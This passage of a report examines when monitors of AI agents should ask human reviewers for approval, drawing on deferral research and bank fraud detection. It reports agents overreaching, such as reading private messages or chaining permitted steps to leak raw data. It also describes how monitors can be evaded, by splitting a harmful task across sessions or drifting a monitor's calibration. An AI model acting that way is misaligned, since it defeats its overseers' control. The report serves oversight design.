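The brackets jump between 0 and 1, so standard training methods, which improve a model in small steps, can't use this loss directly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a smooth replacement that leads to the same best rule if there is enough data. The replacement adds "defer" to the answers the classifier can give and rewards that answer on cases the expert got right.

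Chow's rule, by contrast, depends only on the monitor's uncertainty, so it treats two actions with the same estimated risk alike. Suppose a monitor estimates a 1% risk both for deleting branches that the user may or may not have meant to delete and for running an obscure shell command. If the user is right 95% of the time about their own intentions, asking about the branches lowers the expected loss by 0.89. If the user treats the shell command as the testers treated theirs, asking about it lowers the expected loss by only 0.10. If each question adds a loss of 0.2, the monitor should ask about the branches but decide on the shell command without asking.

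To learn this difference, the monitor needs records of how reviewers responded to harmful actions, and such records are scarce. An operator could collect them as Anthropic did, by inserting dangerous commands that never run.

A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Their system counts the cases it has already sent to the reviewer, so it may send a hard case to a fresh reviewer and decide a similar one itself later. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification, but the reviewers were simulated, and their accuracy followed a preset curve that rose as they warmed up and fell as they tired.

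### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. They tested this on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of all days and 93.05% of the days it handed over. With simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%.

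The model was no worse on the days it handed over because the rule also considers how serious a mistake would be. In their main example, a missed warm day has a cost of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. Applied to the running example, their rule gives the expected loss from asking a reviewer as

*d* + (1 − *a*) × (100*p* + 1 − *p*)

where *a* is the reviewer's accuracy, *d* is the loss from the review itself and *p* is the probability of harm. The monitor should ask if this is lower than the loss from deciding now. If the review itself adds no loss, the break-even accuracy is:

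| Probability of harm | Best decision without review | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Allow | 91% |
| 0.5% | Allow | 67% |
| 1% | Block | 50% |
| 5% | Block | 84% |
| 10% | Block | 92% |

At 1%, allowing and blocking are almost equally good, so a reviewer only slightly better than a coin toss would help.

The formula assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on harmful and harmless actions, but reviewers who approve nearly everything are less accurate on harmful ones. Suppose 1% of the actions under review are harmful, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of the rest. They are right 96% of the time, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.08 for following their decisions, but the actual expected loss is 0.89. A reviewer who approved every action would be right 99% of the time, yet following that reviewer would lead to a slightly higher expected loss than blocking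 every action. The operator therefore has to measure separately how often reviewers approve harmful actions and how often they refuse harmless ones.

Chow's rule did better on the river data than more elaborate rules for choosing cases. Its average cost was 0.42 per day, compared with 0.57 for a model trained to predict the classifier's errors, and 1.05 and 1.31 for two adapted learning-to-defer methods. Yu and colleagues trained those two methods without changing the underlying classifier, so the result doesn't rule out gains from training the classifier and the deferral method together.

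### Asking fewer questions

Defenders of human review can reply that the fault lies in the prompts, which are too frequent and tell people too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

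*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect of asking a human reviewer less often. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending all 125 test actions to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. The improvement follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Two thirds of the test actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking, so 64% would be far too high a share to send to a reviewer in ordinary work.

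*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no such benefit in an experiment where 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages.

| Who decided what to ask | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
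|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, but people did not examine those ten more carefully. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten may have restored little attention. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed when the assistant asked about every action.

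People who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They approved two thirds of the overreach that those rules sent back to them. Yan can't say why the rate was so high, since the comparison covers only actions that people had chosen to be asked about. But "ask" was clearly not a cautious middle option for these users.

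### Asking better questions

There is stronger evidence for better prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw rows.

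The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and had them judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column below applies the resulting error rates to an action with a 1% risk, under the 100-to-1 losses and before counting the delay.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time | Expected loss avoided |
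|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16 s | 0.36 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23 s | 0.46 |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 39 s | 0.54 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33 s | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last version adds a sentence saying that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting log entries. This may have helped further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each version.

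Even the short description did much better than the prompts in Anthropic's study, perhaps because every second request the volunteers saw was unsafe. People who expect unsafe requests have a reason to read carefully, so the same prompts might help much less when a user sees one harmful request in a thousand. Clearer displays can also mislead users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned view of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

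### Keeping reviewers alert to rare harm

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this with images of blood cells in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed about half of those images. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because the students all leaned towards "not cancerous". Adding reviewers to an approval queue could fail in the same way.

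The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images were test items, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the other images, but they made up either 20% or 50% of the test items. When 20% of the test items were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the rest. They missed fewer and raised more false alarms when the share was 50%.

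An operator could do the same with permission prompts, by mixing in dangerous commands that never run and telling reviewers how they did. Whether making reviewers more suspicious helps depends on how many of the actions they see are dangerous. If 1% are, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point justifies raising the false-alarm rate by about one point. If 0.1% are, it justifies a rise of only a tenth of a point, so making reviewers more suspicious would probably do more harm than good unless the monitor first filtered out most of the harmless actions.

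People's alertness after a visible failure may also fade quickly, though the evidence comes from a small number of cases. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug the available checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such bugs when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come between the failure and the bug.

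Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. They propose rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important steps. Test prompts could show whether this works by tracking how often reviewers approve harmful actions, which real traffic rarely reveals.

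## Holding and reviewing payments in fraud detection

A bank can approve a payment, decline it, hold it or ask the customer for more proof, and fraudsters change tactics when a check starts to work. Banks learn about many of the frauds they miss from customers, who complain when money disappears, while operators of agent monitors may have to plant dangerous commands to find out what their reviewers miss.

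### One card payment and one bank transfer

Suppose a customer in France orders headphones for €180 from an online shop. The shop's payment provider sends the request to the bank that issued the card. The customer normally has to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint, which is called strong customer authentication. The bank then approves or declines the payment. If the bank approves it, the shop can still hold the order before posting the headphones. If a thief used the card, the real cardholder may notice weeks later and ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment.

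Suppose a customer in the United Kingdom asks their bank to send £8,000 to someone they have never paid before. The customer has passed authentication, but a scammer may have talked them into paying. The bank can send the money, question the customer, refuse, or hold the payment while it investigates.

| Choice | Card payment | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or decline automatically | Seconds | Seconds |
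| Ask the customer for proof | While the customer waits at the checkout | Before the money leaves |
| Hold and investigate | Until the shop ships the goods | Up to four business days in the UK |
| Learn of a mistake | Weeks or months later, by chargeback | When the customer realises and reports it |

Some transfers move too fast for a person to review. In the EU, an instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*.

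The shop has more time, so it can weigh the cost of an investigation against the money at risk. If an investigation costs €3 in staff time and always detects fraud, and shipping a fraudulent order loses its full price, the shop should investigate when the probability of fraud is above 3 divided by the price in euros. That threshold is 10% for a €30 cable, 1.7% for the headphones and 0.2% for a €1,500 laptop. *FraudFox* (2026) derives a rule for accepting or investigating orders that also counts the loss from false alarms. The boundary between the two choices in that rule is also a hyperbola.

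### When a provider may skip authentication

Authentication slows down honest customers, and some of them abandon the purchase. European law therefore lets a payment provider skip it for low-risk remote payments of up to €500, but only if the provider's fraud rate is within a limit, which is lower for larger payments. The limits below come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017). The other two columns show each limit multiplied by the largest payment it covers.

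| Payment up to | Limit for cards | Expected fraud per card payment | Limit for transfers | Expected fraud per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

The legal text, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent or unauthorised remote payments of one type divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. Authenticated payments count towards the total, and fraud counts even if the provider recovered the money. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% may skip authentication for the €180 headphones but not for a €400 phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption has to meet the limit.

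The limits work roughly like a value-of-information rule, since authentication can't save more than the expected loss from fraud. Suppose a €250 card payment has a 0.06% risk of fraud, and authentication would stop 80% of fraud. Authentication then saves 12 cents on average. If it makes 3% of honest customers give up, and the shop loses a €25 profit each time, it costs about 75 cents on average, so the provider should skip it. Authentication becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 0.4%. The figures for customers and shops are invented, but they show why a firm's average fraud rate is not enough to decide whether to authenticate a particular payment. The law also requires the provider to analyse the individual payment in real time for signs such as unusual spending.

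The exemption differs from a pure value-of-information rule in two ways. It does not depend on the cost of authentication, so a provider whose fraud rate stays above the limit must authenticate even when the check costs more than it saves. It also commits the provider in advance, because a provider that keeps letting too much fraud through loses the exemption for all its payments of that size, including the harmless ones. This potential loss and the provider's liability for unauthorised payments it did not authenticate give it a reason to keep checking risky payments.

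But the rule reacts slowly. If fraud at the provider with a 0.05% rate suddenly tripled, the 90-day average would take nine days to pass 0.06% even if customers reported every fraud immediately, and about 39 days if they took a month to report it. At that point the provider only has to notify its regulator. It can keep using the exemption until its rate has been above the limit for two consecutive quarters.

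### Fraud with and without authentication

The latest figures, from the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, put fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The rate was 0.033% for cards and 0.001% for bank transfers.

Within the EEA, unauthenticated card payments had about twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones. When the recipient's provider was outside the EEA, the unauthenticated rate was three times the authenticated rate by value and four times by number of payments. Authenticated bank transfers, however, had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones.

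Neither comparison measures what authentication does, because providers choose which payments to authenticate. The EBA and ECB explain that they tend to authenticate large or risky transfers, while the exempt ones include transfers between a customer's own accounts, which rarely attract fraudsters. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose authentication halves fraud for every kind of transfer, and that low-risk and high-risk transfers have the same total value:

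| Fraud per €1 million | Without authentication | With authentication | Share authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk transfers | €2 | €1 | 10% |
| High-risk transfers | €40 | €20 | 90% |
| All transfers in that column | €5.80 | €18.10 | |

Authenticated transfers appear three times as dangerous, although authentication prevents half the fraud.

The card comparison also mixes different kinds of payment. Unauthenticated card payments include contactless purchases in shops, which have very little fraud, and remote purchases, which have much more. A provider could measure the effect of authentication by authenticating a random share of the payments it would normally exempt, although fraudsters might adapt to any permanent change.

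Risk analysis was the most common exemption for remote card payments in 2024, accounting for about 29% of those without authentication. The fraud rate on these payments was about 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second. Both rates are above the 0.06% limit for payments up to €250, but providers could still have complied with the law because the limit applies to all of a provider's remote card payments together. Lower fraud among authenticated payments can offset higher fraud among exempt ones.

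The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that qualify for common exemptions from authentication. Fraudsters can also deceive the real customer into authenticating a payment. If a thief with a stolen card passes authentication 5% of the time and the real customer passes 97% of the time, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 and is strong evidence that the payment is genuine. A customer deceived by a scammer passes as often as any other customer, so the ratio is close to 1. Huertas and Schmidt, in *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*, put the share of transfer fraud that involved manipulating the payer at roughly 65% by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

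### Holding a suspicious transfer

A bank that suspects such a scam needs evidence that authentication can't provide, and collecting it takes time. Since 30 October 2024, UK regulations have let payment providers delay some transfers beyond the usual limit, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, puts the maximum at four business days.

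FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) gives the time limits for holding a payment. If the customer orders the £8,000 payment on a Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can then hold the money until the end of Friday. It can't hold every large payment while it looks for grounds. It can delay a payment only to decide whether to make it, and for no longer than necessary. It must also tell the customer about the delay.

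Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on what the bank can find out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the payment is a scam that would lose the whole £8,000. Suppose also that refusing an honest payment causes a loss of £100, delaying one causes a loss of £20, and the investigation wrongly refuses 5% of honest payments. The expected losses are:

| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Send now | £400 |
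| Refuse now | £95 |
| Hold, if the investigation misses 10% of scams | £64 |
| Hold, if it misses 30% | £144 |

Holding is the best choice only if the investigation misses fewer than about 18% of scams. A phone call to the customer may miss more than that, because scammers often tell victims what to say to the bank. Information about the receiving account may help more, since coaching the victim doesn't change it.

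The bank may also weigh these losses differently from its customer. Across the EEA, customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024. A bank that paid only the other 15% would count a cost of £60 for sending the money at once, less than the £95 for refusing. In the UK, a requirement to reimburse victims of these scams took effect on 7 October 2024, and the delay power was meant to support it. It is still unclear whether the delays have reduced fraud. Comparing losses before and after would not separate their effect from that of the reimbursement requirement, because the two changes came only three weeks apart.

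Singapore allows a much broader hold. Under the Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict a person's banking and credit facilities. Before doing so, an officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, 2025).

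| | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The payment provider | A police officer |
| What is on hold | One payment | A person's banking and credit facilities |
| Longest duration | Four business days | 30 days, with up to five extensions of up to 30 days each |

The order can therefore last 180 days. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the person can apply to the police for access to money for daily expenses and appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

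The Singapore approach suits a victim who would respond to one blocked transfer by trying another bank or withdrawing cash. It also restricts payments nobody suspected, so a mistaken order does far more damage than a mistaken four-day delay. An operator of an AI agent faces a similar choice between holding one suspicious action and suspending the agent's access to all its tools.

### Declined payments and missing outcomes

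Banks find out whether most of the payments they approve were fraudulent, but they never find out whether a payment they declined would have been. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can make a fraud detector look much better than it is.

Suppose 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and a bank declines 1,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Chargebacks later reveal the 100 frauds it approved. If the bank counts every declined payment as fraud, its records will differ sharply from the truth:

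| | Bank's records | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Total frauds | 1,100 | 200 |
| Share of fraud caught | 91% | 50% |
| Declined payments that were honest | 0 | 900 |

A new model trained on these records would learn to decline the same 900 honest payments. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a version of this problem, in which some labels became wrong after the first period. The operator believed the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases, but the true rate was much higher.

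Leaving declined payments out of the records avoids the false labels but removes the most suspicious cases from the data. A better remedy is a control group, which *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses. The bank could approve a random 10% of the payments it would otherwise decline. In the example, about 10 of these 100 payments would turn out to be fraudulent, so the bank could estimate that about 100 of the original 1,000 were fraudulent. At an average of €80 a payment, the approved fraud would cost about €800. The estimate would be rough with so few cases. The bank could reasonably exclude very large payments from the control group.

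An agent monitor has the same problem because a command it blocks never runs, although a system like Caper can first run the command in a container and observe its effects. Testing a payment this way would not reveal whether the payer is a thief. However, a bank can expect chargebacks to reveal much of the fraud it misses, while nobody may ever notice that an agent copied a confidential file.

The same bias arises when investigators see only the cases a model selects. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studies how a model learns from the insurance claims it sends for investigation, and warns that this selection can stop it from ever learning the true pattern. Insurers therefore have to balance catching the kinds of fraud they already recognise against looking for new ones. A monitor that never checks the actions it rates as safe similarly can't correct those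 ratings.

### How old the evidence may be

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines when late and incomplete outcomes justify letting a model approve or block payments without an analyst. Deng proved that no amount of past data can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Because the outcomes of today's payments have not arrived, the same records are consistent with every payment the model now approves being honest and with every one being fraudulent.

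Deng's method makes the assumption explicit. It works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts audit a random share of payments, including ones the model would handle automatically.
2. Once the outcomes are known, the method calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each range of scores.
3. It adds an allowance for change, equal to the average age of the outcomes multiplied by the fastest rate of change the firm considers plausible.
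4. If the total is within the firm's limit, the model may decide payments in that range alone. Analysts decide the rest.

Suppose the firm wants at most 1% fraud among automatic approvals, with 95% confidence. For a single score range, 299 audits with no fraud are enough if the fraud rate doesn't change. If the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month and the outcomes are three months old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.3 points since then. The firm would then need to show that the earlier rate was at most 0.7%, which takes 427 audits with no fraud. If the outcomes are ten months old, the possible rise is the full 1 point, so no number of audits is enough. Testing many score ranges repeatedly, as Deng does, requires more evidence.

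Deng tested the method on three public datasets with simulated audits. These results assume no change in fraud over time:

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Total share reviewed by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts also audited some of the automatic decisions (about 10%, 20% and 30% in the three tests). On Elliptic++, a dataset for detecting financial crime in cryptocurrency, audits took more of the analysts' time than the cases the model left to them. Too few audits delayed automation, but past some point more audits only added work. Since the tests used existing datasets, they don't show how fraudsters would have reacted to the automatic approvals.

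### Scarce investigators

Card issuers face this trade-off every day. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that can raise only a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators check these alerts and soon report whether they were right. For all other payments, the system must wait until enough time has passed to treat the outcome as known.

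The system trains one model on the recent alerts and another on the older payments, then takes a weighted average of their scores. In a single model, a hundred recent alerts would have little influence among hundreds of thousands of older payments. The model trained on alerts can pick up a new kind of fraud quickly, but its data includes only suspicious payments. The other model's data covers a full range of payments but may be out of date. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) summarises a method by Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues that also combines investigators' feedback with delayed outcomes, and retrains every day on a moving window of payments.

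When several analysts share the work, the system also has to decide who gets which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this problem with a method called DeCCaF. Suppose two analysts each have time for one case, and their reviews would avoid these losses:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | €30 | €25 |
| Analyst 2 | €28 | €5 |

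Analyst 1 is better at both cases. Giving each case in turn to the best analyst still free would send A to Analyst 1 and B to Analyst 2, avoiding a loss of €35. Sending A to Analyst 2 and B to Analyst 1 would avoid a loss of €53. Considering one case at a time can't produce this better assignment, because the value of sending A to Analyst 1 depends on which other cases are waiting.

*FiFAR* (2023) provides a dataset for testing such methods. It contains synthetic bank-account fraud, 50 simulated analysts with different biases, and 300 test scenarios that vary conditions such as the analysts' capacity. Because the analysts are simulated, researchers can see how each one would have judged every case, which allows controlled comparisons. But the analysts' mistakes follow rules written for the simulation, so good results on *FiFAR* don't establish that a method would help a real fraud team.

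### Sequential methods on fraud data

There is little field evidence on sequential tests for payment fraud. Most relevant studies replay recorded data, and several concern other kinds of fraud.

*SAFE* (2018), by Zheng, Yuan and Wu, is designed to detect fraudulent users early. After each user action, a neural network estimates a hazard, the current rate at which fraud is likely to occur. The model combines the hazards so far into a survival probability, the chance that the user has not yet turned to fraud. With hazards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, for example, this probability is *e*^−0.55, or about 58%. The model raises an alarm when the probability gets low enough.

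Hazards can't be negative, so the survival probability never rises and the model never withdraws an alarm. Zheng and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, but it also means harmless activity can't clear a user of suspicion. With a hazard of just 0.01 per action, the survival probability falls below 50% after 70 actions, so the network has to estimate extremely low hazards for long-standing honest users. CUSUM avoids this drift because harmless observations lower its score.

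*SAFE* did better than ordinary classifiers and other survival models on two real datasets. Its training method allows for labels that come after the fraud began, such as the date when a platform suspended an account. Account suspensions are not payment outcomes, though, and no live payments were held during the tests.

*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) applies CUSUM to a neighbouring problem, fraud in networks where users rate one another's trustworthiness, and finds no earlier work that did so. Hospitals had long used the same kind of test to detect a rise in the death rate among a surgeon's patients.

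Payment systems may have less need for a separate stopping rule because they can check a customer's history and still decide at once. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses a language model that reads a limited window of the customer's earlier payments and assigns the new one a risk level before it settles. Fixed rules then adjust borderline cases, blocking some at level 3 and releasing some at level 4. The system later revises these rules using the frauds it missed and an estimate of how many legitimate payments it blocked. It reviews each payment once, alongside the customer's history, much like an agent monitor that reads the transcript before each action.

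Accumulating evidence by customer also fails against some attacks. The EBA and ECB mention fraudsters who test many card numbers. Each card may show only one odd payment, so a running sum for each card would never reach a boundary. A sum for each shop or device could reach one, just as the detector for carpet-bombing attacks adds up traffic by destination. If an opponent spread a harmful task over many agent sessions, the monitor would similarly need one sum for the account they share.

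*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that fraudsters sometimes go back to old methods to see whether they work again. A rule that has caught nothing for a year may therefore still be worth keeping. The review also distinguishes fraudsters' gradual changes from sudden, innocent ones, such as a platform redesigning its checkout. A monitor should recalibrate quickly after an innocent change, but if it keeps adjusting to recent traffic that contains undetected fraud, a patient opponent can get it to accept behaviour it would once have flagged.
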